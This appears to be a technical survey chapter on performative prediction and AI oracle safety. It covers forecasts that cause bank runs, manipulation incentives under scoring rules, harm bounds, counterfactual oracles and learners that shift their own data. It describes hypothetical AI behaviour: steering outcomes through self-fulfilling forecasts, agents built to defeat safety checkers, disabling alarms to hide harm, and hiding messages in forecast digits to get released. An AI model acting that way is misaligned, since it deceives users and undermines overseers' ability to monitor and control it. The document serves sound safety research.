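*Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2024) lists several ways this incentive could arise by accident. A model might learn to search through possible answers and compare their expected scores. Economic competition could have the same effect without any search. If customers keep the forecasting service with the better record, a service that happens to announce bank runs will outlast one that happens to calm depositors.

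The best-scoring forecast at the bank is at least correct, but when the true probability changes smoothly with the forecast, the best-scoring forecast is usually incorrect. Suppose the true probability of an event is 24 percent plus one fifth of the published forecast. The only self-consistent forecast is 30 percent, with an expected loss of 0.210. A forecaster who publishes 23.3 percent lowers the true probability to 28.7 percent and has an expected loss of 0.207. With a stronger reaction, such as 12 percent plus three fifths of the forecast, 30 percent is still the only self-consistent forecast, but a forecast of 0 percent scores best, even though the true probability is then 12 percent.

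This happens because a small misreport near the self-consistent forecast barely reduces accuracy but has a larger effect on how predictable the event is. *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) proves that for every strictly proper scoring rule, there are reaction curves whose only self-consistent forecast does not get the best score. If the curve is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth ones, with probability one no forecast strictly between 0 and 100 percent is both self-consistent and the best-scoring.

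They also limit how wrong the best-scoring forecast can be. When forecasts of a yes-or-no event are scored by squared error, the gap between the forecast and the truth is at most the steepest slope of the reaction curve times the forecast's distance from 50 percent. In the first example, this limit is 0.2 × 26.7, or 5.3 percentage points, which equals the actual gap. In simulations with simple reaction curves, errors of more than 5 to 10 percent were common.

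Changing the scoring rule helps only up to a point. *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (Chan, 2022) describes a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate within one model of yes-or-no forecasts. Oesterheld and colleagues prove a more general result for yes-or-no events: if the slope has a known limit, a designer can make the error as small as they like by choosing the right scoring rule. But the stakes under such a rule vary enormously with the forecast. They compare using one to paying a human expert millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and they prove that every rule with such small errors has this defect. For three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

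Even a rule that produces nearly correct forecasts favours some self-consistent forecasts over others. Oesterheld and colleagues describe a smoother bank-run curve with self-consistent forecasts at 10, 60 and 90 percent. Their special rules always give the best score to either the highest or the lowest of these, so the forecaster has a reason to influence the bank's future.

Their preferred remedy is to change what the forecaster optimises. At each step, the forecaster treats the current reaction as fixed and adjusts the forecast to match it, getting no credit for changing the reaction. Under suitable conditions, the process ends at a self-consistent forecast, and the starting point determines which one. On their bank-run curve, a forecaster who starts at 59 percent ends at 10 percent, and one who starts at 61 percent ends at 90 percent. The remedy removes the motive to cause a run, but a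 run may still depend on an arbitrary starting value.

### Competing forecasters

A forecaster could instead predict what would happen under each decision the reader might make. If a forecast affects the outcome only through the reader's decision, it cannot change what would happen under any given decision. But the forecaster can still influence which decision the reader makes.

Hudson illustrates this with an example from Othman and Sandholm, which can be applied to a clinic choosing between two treatments. Treatment A cures 50 percent of patients and treatment B cures 25 percent. The clinic chooses the treatment with the better forecast, and the forecaster's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the actual outcome. An honest forecaster leads the clinic to choose A and expects a score of −0.69. A forecaster who claims that A cures only 20 percent leads the clinic to choose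 B, whose results are more predictable, and expects a higher score of −0.56. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can prevent this with a single forecaster if the reader always takes the option that looks best. A reader who sometimes chooses at random can get honest forecasts, but the clinic would then have to give some patients a treatment it believes is worse.

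Hudson proposes using at least two forecasters, each of whom receives their own score minus the average score of the others. If B is easier to predict, it is easier for every forecaster, so none gains an advantage by leading the clinic to choose it. The clinic also judges each treatment by the most favourable forecast it receives. If one of two forecasters lies about A and the other is honest, the clinic still chooses A, and the liar expects a score 0.22 below the honest forecaster's. If both tell the same lie, the clinic chooses B and both net scores are zero, but either could gain 0.22 by telling the truth about A. So this lie cannot persist in equilibrium, where no forecaster can do better by changing their own report.

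Hudson's main theorem extends this to any finite set of actions and outcomes. In every equilibrium, the reader takes the action they would choose if they knew the true probabilities, and every forecaster is honest about that action. Hudson also proves that only zero-sum scoring achieves this. In a toy experiment, zero-sum training improved accuracy and could remove manipulation that models had already learned.

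The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities. Two copies of the same model would probably share their mistakes, and competition cannot expose a mistake that both make. The scoring controls only incentives that come from scores, so it would not stop two forecasters who both wanted patients to receive treatment B for some other reason. The method is also better suited to a clinic making one decision than to a bank whose fate depends on thousands of depositors, none of whom asked for the forecast.

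### Treating an answer as an intervention

In their 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues handle the problem by having the predictor estimate how people would react to each possible answer and a separate program choose which answer to release.

The predictor treats a published answer as an intervention, meaning a value set from outside. Suppose the system publishes a forecast that a bank run is 97 percent likely. The predictor then changes its estimate of what depositors will do next, but not of what the bank lost last year. If it treated the forecast as evidence, it might conclude that the bank had already lost a lot of money, since an honest forecaster would publish such a figure about a failing bank.

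The program can then query the predictor, for each q, for the probability of a run if the program published q. The answers form the reaction curve, which the program searches for self-consistent forecasts, the points where the answer equals q. Each query has a single correct answer under the posterior, even when the curve has several self-consistent forecasts or none. The predictor's training target is therefore unambiguous, and ambiguity arises only when the program decides what to publish.

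Because its training is consequence-invariant, the predictor is also not rewarded for the run it could cause. To keep the training consequence-invariant, developers cannot choose between versions by comparing their errors after release. They can add the outcomes to a later data set as ordinary observations, though this is harder to do safely than it sounds. Bengio and colleagues suggest teaching the predictor how people respond to forecasts by deliberately creating small cases of performative prediction and including the results in the training data.

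### Choosing among self-consistent forecasts

A forecaster can have a lot of room to steer the outcome while publishing only honest forecasts. In an example from the 2026 paper, a number goes up or down by one at each step, and the chance that it goes up equals the published forecast whenever that forecast is between 25 and 75 percent. Every forecast in this range is self-consistent. Someone who wanted the number to reach 100 could publish 75 percent whenever it was lower and 25 percent whenever it was higher. Every forecast would be correct, and the number would move toward 100 by an average of half a unit per step.

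Bengio and colleagues require the program to choose by explicit, audited criteria. They allow it, for example, to prefer the forecast that gives the harm event a lower probability. If the harm event is a bank run, the program then publishes the 30 percent forecast. The people who defined the harm event have thus made the choice, and others can inspect it.

This is better than a hidden preference inside the predictor, but an audited criterion can still be a bad one. If no forecast is self-consistent, Bengio and colleagues suggest publishing one that comes as close as possible. For the dam, that forecast is just below 50 percent, which is wrong by about 30 points and leaves an 80 percent chance of failure. A forecast of exactly 50 percent is wrong by 40 points but reduces the chance of failure to 10 percent, so the criterion selects the more dangerous forecast. The rejection rule may not help,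 because the forecast adds no risk if the dam also has an 80 percent chance of failing when the oracle stays silent.

A program that chose by harm alone would mislead everyone about the dam by publishing 50 percent, a figure its own calculations contradict. It would be better to publish a conditional forecast that gives an 80 percent chance of failure if nobody repairs the dam and a 10 percent chance if engineers do. Both figures are correct whatever people decide, as long as the forecast affects the dam only through repairs. Conditional forecasts are less useful for a bank run, because they would have to assume how depositors react, and that reaction is nearly the same thing as the run.

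The harm event also gives no guidance when the choice is not between a harmful outcome and a harmless one. Suppose an election has two self-consistent forecasts, one giving a candidate a 45 percent chance of winning and the other 55 percent. Either forecast helps somebody, and the program cannot choose between them by accuracy on past data or by consistency. One reasonable standard is to choose the forecast closest to what would happen if the oracle said nothing. If the candidate would then have a 52 percent chance, the program publishes 55 percent. This limits the oracle's influence, but it favours whoever is already ahead. Choosing at random would favour neither candidate in advance, but a coin flip would then influence the election. The 2026 paper requires designers to state their standard openly but leaves the choice of standard to them.

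### What becomes of the harm bounds

A harm bound can account for people's reactions to an answer if the situation whose risk it limits includes the answer's release. Bengio and colleagues let the probability of harm depend on any context, so the context can include "the oracle published this answer" or "the oracle refused to answer". The true hypothesis must then describe how people respond to both.

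Suppose patients at the clinic might stop an essential treatment after reading about the drug. The harm event is that a patient becomes seriously ill. The plausible set contains two hypotheses about the patients.

| What the oracle does | Harm if patients are calm | Harm if patients are anxious | Harm bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports a 2.2% risk of a reaction | 1% | 8% | 8% |
| Refuses to answer | 1% | 5% | 5% |
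| Reports the risk and explains how to keep taking the treatment safely | 1% | 2% | 2% |

With a limit of 4 percent, the bare figure and silence both fail the rule's test, and only the third response passes. If the designers had not calculated a bound for silence, they would have treated it as safe.

The bound for dependent data suits this use because the bounds for all possible answers are valid at the same time whenever the true hypothesis is in the plausible set. The program can therefore compare a thousand answers and release the one with the lowest bound without weakening the guarantee. A bound that held for each answer separately with 95 percent probability would give much less protection, since the program might pick an answer whose risk it had underestimated.

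The harm bound does not require the answer to be self-consistent or even true. For example, publishing a forecast of 50 percent for the dam is safe, even though the forecast is false. Designers who want both honesty and safety therefore need to check for each separately.

The harder condition to meet is that the plausible set contains a correct account of how people react. Before an oracle has published anything, there are no data on how people respond to it, so the competing hypotheses that readers are calm or anxious keep the relative weights the prior gave them. The 2026 paper addresses part of this problem by assuming that every future event shares a causal mechanism with some past event. People have long reacted to newspapers and doctors, but a much more persuasive source may affect them differently. A hypothesis based only on reactions to human advice could badly underestimate the effect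 of an AI's explanations.

### A hypothesis that has to contain the oracle

For a single answer, a hypothesis needs to describe only how people react to the text they read, not how the oracle produced it. Longer periods are harder. Whether a patient is harmed next year may depend on answers the oracle gives before then, so a complete hypothesis about the patient must also predict the oracle.

The oracle calculates its answers from all the hypotheses on its list, so a hypothesis that predicts the oracle has to reproduce that calculation. Suppose the list contains every program that runs in under an hour. Calculating the posterior involves running all of them, which takes far more than an hour. The true hypothesis includes the oracle, so it may be too slow to be on the list. Raising the limit to two hours makes the oracle slower too, so the problem returns. If the list contains all programs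 without a time limit, no program can calculate the exact posterior average, so a world containing such an ideal oracle might not correspond to any program on the list.

Game theorists encountered the same difficulty with players who learn to predict one another. A player's prior contains a "grain of truth" if it gives positive weight to what the other players actually do. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that also contains the best strategies of players who reason about that class. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) solves a general version using an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device. When any definite answer would make itself false, the device answers at random. The resulting class contains all computable strategies and Bayesian players' best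 responses to them. The device is not computable, but programs can approximate it ever more closely.

This shows that realizability and self-reference are compatible in theory. A real oracle is a finite program, so some program describes a world that contains it, and a sufficiently broad prior gives that program positive weight. The remaining difficulty is practical, because the oracle would have to evaluate a hypothesis that takes longer to run than the oracle itself. It could therefore only approximate the hypothesis's predictions, and the harm bounds do not cover the resulting errors.

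The 2026 design avoids some of this circularity. Its hypotheses have separate variables for the oracle's released answers, including answers to questions about other answers. Because an intervention can set these variables directly, a hypothesis only has to predict what people do after each possible answer. But to assess a whole deployment, the system still has to predict which answers it will release, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to model a predictor that is part of the world.

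### The agent that does the opposite

Franco and Gershenson (2026) present a more direct objection in *Pandora's Toolbox or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*. For any program that checks an AI agent and always answers "safe" or "unsafe", they construct an agent that contains a copy of the checker and runs it on the agent's own code, which a standard theorem of computer science makes possible. The agent does something harmless if the checker answers "unsafe" and something dangerous if it answers "safe", so the checker is always wrong about this agent. Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument.

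The agent creates the same difficulty as the dam, since either verdict becomes wrong once the agent reacts to it. Replacing the verdict with a probability helps only if the agent reacts smoothly. If the checker reports a probability q of harm and the agent then does harm with probability 1 − q, a forecast of 50 percent stays correct. But someone who wanted to defeat the checker would build an agent that always does harm when q is below 50 percent and never otherwise, so that no forecast stays correct.

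For safety, however, the direction of the error matters. When a cautious checker calls the contrary agent "unsafe", the agent behaves harmlessly. This false alarm wastes a useful agent but hurts nobody. A harm bound is designed to err in the same direction, because it must be at least as high as the true risk but need not equal it.

Abstention has a similar drawback. Franco and Gershenson consider a certifier that is never wrong but may fail to give a verdict. They construct an agent that keeps checking whether the certifier has approved it and becomes dangerous if the certifier ever does. A certifier that is never wrong cannot approve this agent, so the agent stays harmless forever. This does not rule out a system that refuses whenever it is unsure, but any such system will fail to approve at least one safe agent.

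The impossibility results assume unlimited time, memory or numerical range. If an agent has limits on all three, a program can in principle determine whether it is safe, but the computation required can be enormous. A checker that can only observe the agent's choices may have to test every memory state the agent could reach. An agent that stores ten items with ten possible values each has more than ten billion states. This is a worst case, and engineers can choose agents that are easier to check.

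Franco and Gershenson also discuss probabilistic definitions of safety, such as a low chance that a typical user's request leads to danger. They consider these guarantees extremely weak because an attacker doesn't send typical requests. That objection holds for guarantees about average use, but a harm bound covers each action in its own context, even when that context is an attacker's request, as long as the true hypothesis is in the plausible set.

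They extend their argument to chatbots by comparing a person who follows a chatbot's advice to a computer that runs a program it receives as data. On this view, nobody can verify in general whether a text will lead its reader to do harm. The comparison is loose, because people forget and refuse instructions, but a person with a copy of the oracle could behave like the contrary agent by asking the copy what the oracle predicts about them and then doing something else. The true hypothesis would have to describe both the person and the copy, including the copy's predictions about the person, so the harm bound would depend on the oracle's ability to model itself.

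## What has to be independent, and when it is

When people act on an oracle's answers, they can change the data it later learns from, the questions they ask it next and the way they record harm. Each of these changes can undermine a guarantee that assumes it doesn't happen.

### Observations and earlier answers

An oracle that forecasts eclipses can safely learn from its own track record, because its forecasts do not affect eclipses. The clinic is in a similar position if it enrols patients by a fixed rule and the drug's effect does not depend on what anyone expects.

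*Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a case in which asthma patients appeared to be at lower risk from pneumonia. They did well because doctors already treated them more aggressively, so a hospital that relaxed their care in response to a prediction of low risk would have harmed them.

Suppose 5 percent of these patients die with intensive care and 20 percent with ordinary care. The hospital reserves intensive care for patients with a predicted risk above 10 percent, and each new model learns only from the latest patients. The first model learns from patients who all had intensive care, so it predicts a 5 percent risk and the hospital gives the next patients ordinary care. The second model learns from those patients and predicts 20 percent, so the hospital returns to intensive care. The cycle repeats indefinitely, and in every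 other round 15 more patients in each hundred die than would have died with intensive care.

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out when repeated retraining settles down. They call a model performatively stable if retraining it on the data that its own use produces gives the same model again. Their theorem uses three numbers:

- the sensitivity ε, which limits how far the distribution of the data moves when the model changes by one unit;
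- the strong convexity γ, which measures how sharply the training loss curves upward around its lowest point;
- the smoothness β, which limits how fast the slope of the loss changes as the model or the data change.

If ε < γ/β, retraining converges to a single stable model from any starting point. When the model changes by one unit, the data move by at most ε, so the slope of the loss changes by at most εβ. Since the loss curves upward at a rate of at least γ, the best model for the new data moves by at most εβ/γ. When this ratio is below 1, each round of retraining brings any two starting models closer together, and they converge to the same model.

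For a single forecast scored by squared error, γ and β are both 2, so the condition is that each extra point in the forecast moves the true probability by less than one point. The hospital violates it, because a tiny change in a prediction near 10 percent changes the death rate by 15 points. Perdomo and colleagues also show that retraining can fail to settle when the loss is not strongly convex, however weakly the data respond to the model. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, stresses that convergence is guaranteed only when all three assumptions hold. This seriously limits the guarantee's use for modern AI, because a neural network's loss is generally not strongly convex in its weights.

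A stable model can still do a lot of harm. Suppose a bank charges borrowers more interest when it predicts a higher risk of default, and the extra interest makes default more likely. Say the default rate is 12 percent plus three fifths of the predicted risk. If the bank starts by predicting zero risk and then updates its prediction to the latest default rate, the rate goes from 12 percent to 19 percent to 24 percent, eventually settling at 30 percent. The prediction is then correct, but 18 of every 100 borrowers default because of the extra interest.

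*Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) proves that the only stable model can have the highest loss of any model when the loss accounts for how the data respond to the model. For example, suppose the probability of an event is 20 percent plus three fifths of the forecast. Retraining always converges to a forecast of 50 percent, which has an expected squared error of 0.25. Every other forecast has a lower error, and a forecast of 0 or 100 percent has an error of 0.20. Perdomo and colleagues give an upper limit on the distance between stable and best-scoring models, but in this example the limit is 60 percentage points and the actual distance is 50.

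The harm bound for dependent data still holds under this feedback, because its hypotheses describe whole sequences of observations, including how people respond to earlier answers. In the hospital, one hypothesis might be that asthma protects patients, so 5 percent die under either kind of care. Another is that intensive care protects them, so 20 percent would die without it. The early records fit both equally well, because every asthma patient had intensive care. If the plausible set contains both, the bound for ordinary care is 20 percent, and a rule that limits the risk of death to 10 percent keeps the patients in intensive care.

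The bound for independent data gives no such protection. If the hypothesis that asthma protects patients starts with more than four times the weight of the other hypothesis, the cautious rule selects it and reports 5 percent. Waiting for retraining to settle would not help, because a hospital with a settled policy gives these patients the same care every time, so it learns nothing about the alternative.

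### When a learner gains by shifting its data

In the hospital and the bank, the training does not favour a model for changing the data. Krueger and colleagues tested whether training could begin to do so without anyone changing the measure of success. They call an incentive hidden if the learner behaves as though it did not exist. In their small tests, a learner can improve its score either by predicting well or by making its future data easier to predict.

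In one test, the learner predicts two random numbers that average zero, so the best prediction for both is zero. If it predicts more than 0.5 for one of them, it loses some accuracy now, but the other number becomes perfectly predictable at the next step. Learners almost never did this under ordinary training. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs many learners in parallel and periodically replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth. With large populations, the learners often predicted more than 0.5, because those that happened to make their later predictions easier had better scores when the copies were made.

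In another test, an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Defecting earns half a point more now but lowers the next step's reward by a full point. The researchers set the agent to count only the immediate reward, so it should always defect. Population-based training again often led to cooperation.

Q-learning, a standard method, also learned to cooperate in three of five runs, without any selection between learners. The agent usually repeated its last action, so it mostly cooperated after cooperating, which earned 0, and mostly defected after defecting, which earned −0.5. This habit could make cooperating look as good as defecting, even though defecting always earned a higher immediate reward. Restricting an agent to immediate rewards was therefore not enough to hide the incentive.

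Krueger and colleagues tried moving learners between copies of the environment, so that when one learner invests in the future, another benefits. This reduced the unwanted behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although with ten learners and very frequent copying they still cooperated up to 20 percent of the time. The remedy did not work well in a simulated news service, where recommendations changed readers' interests and drove some readers away. Population-based training made the service more accurate sooner, but readers' interests and the mix of readers also changed faster. Among learners with more than 60 percent accuracy, population-based training caused more change than ordinary training at the same accuracy.

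These experiments are small, and the researchers designed each one to include an opportunity to shift the data. They show that selection can reveal an incentive, but not how often it would do so in a large system. A company would be selecting in a similar way if it released several versions of an oracle and kept the one with the best record. The 2026 design forbids this kind of selection.

A later paper, *Recursive Training Loops in LLMs* (2025), examines the feedback itself by studying language models trained repeatedly on generated text. The output lost less quality and diversity when the human text was of high quality and varied in meaning, but more when its vocabulary was more varied. Political bias could grow, shrink or reverse, depending on the political leaning of the human text. Data from one website had little effect on text generated for another, so some feedback may stay within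 the site it came from. The experiments do not test whether a model would learn to cause these shifts because they improve its score.

### Who asks the question

The choice of question can be evidence about which hypothesis is true. Bengio and colleagues (2024) average predictions over hypotheses, assuming that the question is independent of the true hypothesis once the data are known. Suppose two hypotheses each have a weight of 0.5. Under the first, a proposed treatment does harm with probability 0.5, and under the second it does none. The average probability of harm is 0.25.

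Now suppose people are nine times as likely to ask about the treatment if the first hypothesis is true, perhaps because nurses have noticed symptoms that are not yet in the records. Being asked the question should then change the weights to 0.9 and 0.1, which makes the correct average 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. An oracle that ignored this would report 0.25, so a rule with a 30 percent limit would approve the treatment.

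Independence holds if the clinic's software sends the oracle the same questions about every patient. It also holds if a person chooses the question using only the data the oracle has, however cleverly they choose. It fails when the person knows something relevant that isn't in the oracle's data.

The maximum over the plausible set avoids this error. It is 0.5 with either pair of weights, because the weights only determine which hypotheses are in the set. The theorem also covers every question at once, so it holds whether a worried nurse or an adversary chose this one.

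However, the maximum does not correct an error that every hypothesis shares. Suppose 1 percent of patients who fit a description react badly. A nurse who can see early signs asks about 90 percent of the patients who will react and 10 percent of the others. The risk among those she asks about is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.099), or about 8 percent. If the question contains only the description, a bound of 1 percent is correct for all patients who fit the description but far too low for those she asks about. To fix this, the question would have to include the fact that she asked, and the hypotheses would have to account for when she asks.

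People may also be more likely to ask when the bound has failed. Suppose the bound fails in 5 percent of clinics because their data were misleadingly reassuring. If only 10 percent of clinics consider giving the drug to children, and they do so because their data were reassuring, the bound could fail for half the clinics that ask. The original guarantee would still be true, since it counts all clinics, but it would give little assurance to those that asked.

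Selection affects the data as well as the questions. If the clinic reports only patients without reactions, twenty good reports are certain whether reactions are rare or common, so they provide no evidence about which is true. The estimated risk stays at the original average of 5.5 percent instead of falling to 2.2 percent. The model in the 2026 paper by Bengio and colleagues can represent this because it has separate variables for which fact entered the data set and whether that fact is true. But a hypothesis still has to describe the selection correctly, and the paper excludes data that somebody has chosen to steer the oracle.

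### Harm and the record of harm

A harm bound is based on records of harm, so it matters whether the oracle can influence those records. A national death registry that never sees the oracle's answers is largely independent of the oracle, at least in how it records deaths. But a doctor who has just read the oracle's answer that a drug is safe may record a rash caused by the drug as having some other cause.

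Suppose 10 percent of patients react, but doctors record reactions at a rate of 2 percent plus three fifths of the forecast rate. If the model forecasts 10 percent, doctors record 8 percent. After retraining on those records, the model forecasts 8 percent, and doctors record 6.8 percent. With further retraining, the forecast settles at 5 percent, which matches the records but is half the true rate.

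The same problem arises in the 2024 paper, where Bengio and colleagues compare the hypothesis that harm occurred with the hypothesis that somebody recorded harm. The relative weights of the two hypotheses stay fixed while the records are accurate, but when the records fail, they count as evidence against the true hypothesis.

Suppose a patient receives a dose that is almost certain to cause a reaction, but a broken alarm records none. The "occurred" hypothesis might give that record a probability of one in a thousand, while the "recorded" hypothesis, which describes the alarm, gives it a probability close to 1. If the two start with equal weights, "occurred" falls to about 0.001 after one such failure and one in a million after two. With α at 0.0005, "occurred" leaves the plausible set at the second failure. The theorem does not prevent this because it protects the hypothesis that generated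 the data, and the data now come from the faulty recording process.

Keeping both hypotheses in the set can still protect against a *first* act of tampering. Suppose "recorded" has weight 0.99, "occurred" has weight 0.01, and "occurred" also counts tampering with the alarm as harm.

| Proposed action | Harm if "recorded" | Harm if "occurred" | Average | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give the drug | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |
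| Switch off the alarm, then give the drug | 0% | 100% | 1% | 100% |

The average is the same for both actions, so a rule that limits the average to 5 percent would allow the tampering. A rule that limits the maximum would block it before the alarm has failed.

This protection depends on counting tampering itself as harm. If "occurred" counted only reactions to the drug, it would predict 1 percent for the second action too, and the rule would allow it. Accidental failures also weaken the protection, since a few broken alarms can remove "occurred" from the set before anyone tries to tamper. The rule could also block ordinary maintenance, because some plausible hypothesis may treat replacing a worn-out alarm as tampering.

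A more direct remedy is to treat a record as evidence about harm, not as harm itself. In the 2026 design, the data set would contain "the doctor reported no reaction", and whether a reaction occurred would be a separate, hidden variable. The system could then learn that doctors overlook reactions. But the design enters direct measurements as facts, so it could treat a disabled alarm's silence as a true reading. Bengio and colleagues expect such errors to be rare and suggest handling them with quality checks and more frequent abstention. An agent that deliberately disables alarms would make these errors common in the cases that matter.

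### Laws that hold before and after release

Even sound records of the past are useful only if the future resembles the past in some way. The 2026 paper's requirement of shared causal mechanisms is only that the rules linking causes to effects stay the same, as the laws of physics do. This is weaker than assuming i.i.d. data, because the causes themselves can change. If weak kidneys make a drug more dangerous, the clinic can start treating more patients with weak kidneys without changing that effect.

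The requirement is harder to apply to a society that the oracle has changed. Today, a patient who reads a warning may ask a doctor about it. After ten years of accurate answers, patients may follow the oracle without asking a doctor, and doctors may have lost the skill to disagree with it. Someone could defend the requirement by describing people in more detail, so that the rule connecting trust to behaviour stays the same and only the amount of trust changes. This defence always succeeds at the level of physics, but past data may still not show how the rule works at levels of trust nobody has yet reached.

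Suppose trust runs from 0 to 1, and past data cover values up to 0.5. In that range, the share of patients who stop taking a medicine after a warning is 20 percent times their trust. One hypothesis extends this rule to all levels of trust. Another gives the same shares up to 0.5 but a steeply rising share above it. At a trust of 0.9, the first predicts that 18 percent of patients will stop, and the second predicts 70 percent. Both satisfy the requirement, since each applies a single rule to the past and the future. If the second takes 20 more bits to describe, it has about a millionth of the first one's weight, and the weighted average of their predictions is 18 percent. The plausible set includes the second hypothesis only if α is below about one in a million.

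The 2024 bound for dependent data does not need the requirement, because a hypothesis can describe a law that changes on a certain date. But describing the change lowers the true hypothesis's prior weight, so α must be smaller and the rule blocks more harmless actions.

Perdomo and colleagues make a similar assumption about retraining: releasing the same model at two different times produces the same distribution of data. This would fail if the public remembered the last false alarm. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) relaxes the assumption by letting the data also shift for outside reasons. This makes the condition for convergence easier to meet, but the stable model now moves over time, and large outside shifts can leave large gaps between successive stable models. The extension does not cover changes in trust caused by the oracle's own past answers, because those are not outside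 shifts.

A gradual release would provide some of the missing evidence because the 2026 design allows each oracle's data to include the effects of the previous oracle's answers. If a trial raised trust to 0.6, the next oracle could learn whether the share of patients who stop their medicine had begun to rise steeply. But a trial in a few clinics, where patients can still consult doctors who work without the oracle, cannot show what would happen once no such doctors were left.

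## Rewarding only unread answers, or allowing only a short list

The harm bounds apply to a system that reports what it has calculated. Armstrong and O'Rourke start from a worse case, an oracle that maximises reward and would get the most reward by being released. Their two designs leave that motive in place but prevent the oracle from using its answers to act on it. The counterfactual oracle earns reward only for answers that nobody reads. The low-bandwidth oracle can choose only from a list of answers that people already consider safe.

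### A reward for unread answers

The counterfactual oracle handles one question per episode. It produces an answer, and a random device then determines whether anyone will read it. Usually someone does, but only after the system has shut the oracle down with a reward of zero. Occasionally the device triggers an erasure, which means nobody ever sees the answer. An automatic system instead stores it, waits for the outcome and rewards the oracle for accuracy.

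Let F be the quantity in question, such as next year's profit, and let o be the oracle's answer. Let E be the erasure event, and let I_E equal 1 if it happens and 0 if it doesn't. The reward is

R = I_E × S(F, o),

where S is a proper scoring rule. The expected reward is the probability of erasure times the expected score given erasure. The oracle cannot change the probability, so it maximises the score. If the score is minus the squared error, its expected value is

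E[S(F, o) | E] = −Var(F | E) − (E[F | E] − o)².

An oracle rewarded for answers people read could improve both terms, by being accurate and by making the outcome more predictable. When nobody reads the answer, o has no effect on F, so the oracle cannot change the variance. It does best by answering E[F | E], the average outcome when nobody reads the answer.

In the bank example, the chance of a run is 30 percent, but it rises to 97 percent if depositors read a forecast of 50 percent or more. Suppose an answer scores 1 minus its squared error and the device erases 1 percent of answers.

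| Answer | Reward if the oracle is scored on answers people read | Reward after an erasure | Expected reward with 1% erasure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.0079 |
| 97% | 0.97 | 0.34 | 0.0034 |
| A message that gets the oracle released | 1 (the maximum) | 0 | 0 |

An ordinary reward for accuracy favours causing the run and favours escape even more. With erasure, the best of the three answers is 30 percent.

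*Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt et al., 2019) represents rewarding only unread answers with two copies of the world, one in which people read the answer and one in which they don't. The reward depends only on the copy where the answer goes unread, so the oracle has no incentive to influence the one where people read it.

### Forecasts for a world that does not happen

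In Armstrong and O'Rourke's simulation, a small neural network learned to predict the profits of 26 companies almost perfectly in episodes where nobody read the forecast. Its forecasts were still wrong when people read them, because publishing a correct forecast of the profit a company would otherwise have made raised the actual profit by 30 percent. Profits without a published forecast ranged from 0 to 25, so the typical error when people read the forecast was about 4.4 however long the training lasted.

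Heitzig (2026), in *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles Via Lattice Theory*, objects that the counterfactual answer describes the wrong world, because it assumes that nobody reads the answer when the people asking know they will. Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities instead. A fixed rule would determine the set, so the oracle would have nothing to choose. For the dam that engineers repair only after an alarming forecast, the set would include both 10 and 80 percent.

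The objection is right about the companies, because an investor wants to know the profit that will actually follow. It is weaker for warnings. The counterfactual oracle would put the dam's chance of failure at 80 percent, the town would send engineers, and the chance would fall to 10 percent. The town needs the first forecast, even though it no longer matches the actual risk. Holtman (2021) notes in *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* that people who ask about future risks want predictions that prevent themselves from coming true.

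Armstrong (2019), in *Oracles, sequence predictors, and self-confirming predictions*, suggests measuring how much publication matters by comparing two predictions, one that assumes an erasure and one that doesn't. If the two predictions for the bank were 30 and 97 percent, the gap would show that a forecast could cause a run. The prediction that doesn't assume an erasure could manipulate its readers, so the designers would have to compare the two without publishing that one. A small gap would be weak evidence of safety if the system had an incentive to hide a large one.

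### The cost of rare erasures

With a 1 percent erasure rate, the oracle gets feedback on one answer in a hundred. A bank that asks for a forecast every working day would collect about 2.5 graded answers a year and would need 400 years to collect 1,000. A service that answers 1,000 questions a day would need 100 days, plus the time for the last outcomes to arrive, and would withhold 1,000 answers from its customers. At an erasure rate of 10 percent, it would collect as many graded answers in ten days, but it would withhold one answer in ten.

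Armstrong and O'Rourke allow many questions in one episode. Doing so does not change this fraction, but it has the advantage that an erasure hides all the answers together. A forecast about one bank then cannot affect the outcome at another through readers who saw only some of the answers.

The feedback is rare but representative. Christiano's *Counterfactual oversight vs. training data* describes a similar scheme in which people label a random subset of cases after the system has made its decision. Dai's *Counterfactual Oracles = online supervised learning with random selection of training episodes* (2019) points out that erasure also selects training cases at random. If the learner cannot predict which cases will count, it cannot behave well only in those cases. Ordinary training on old data doesn't provide this assurance, because the questions people ask next year may be different.

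This assurance only holds on average, however. Suppose the oracle has a fault that appears only on rare questions about one drug. With a 1 percent erasure rate, people will on average read 99 faulty answers before training catches the first one, however rare the fault is. That is very little protection if a single faulty answer could kill someone.

Holtman erases answers only in the world model that the system uses for planning, so real users receive every answer. But this leaves no real erasures against which to test the system's predictions of what happens when an answer goes unread. The system must learn this from other data, which may be scarce once people rely on the oracle.

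### What independence requires

The proof assumes that an answer has no effect on the outcome if nobody reads it. Armstrong writes this as

P(outcome | history, erasure, p) = P(outcome | history, erasure, p′)

for any two predictions p and p′. Erasing the text is not enough if, say, the bank's staff can see that the oracle produced an unusually long answer.

Even a tiny chance of a leak can affect what a reward-maximising oracle does, because hiding a message in the last digits of a forecast barely lowers its expected score. If the forecast is a long decimal, changing the digits after the fourth place alters it by less than 0.0001, which lowers the expected score by less than 0.00000001. In the bank example, release could raise the reward from 0.79 to 1. Including the message would therefore increase the expected reward if people had more than about a one in 20 million chance of reading an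 "erased" answer and acting on it in time. Rounding forecasts to whole percentages would leave much less room for a message.

The oracle must also be unable to predict which answers will be erased. If the device erased every hundredth answer, the oracle could learn the pattern and be accurate only on those answers. Its reward for the other 99 is zero whatever it writes, so the reward would do nothing to keep those answers accurate or harmless.

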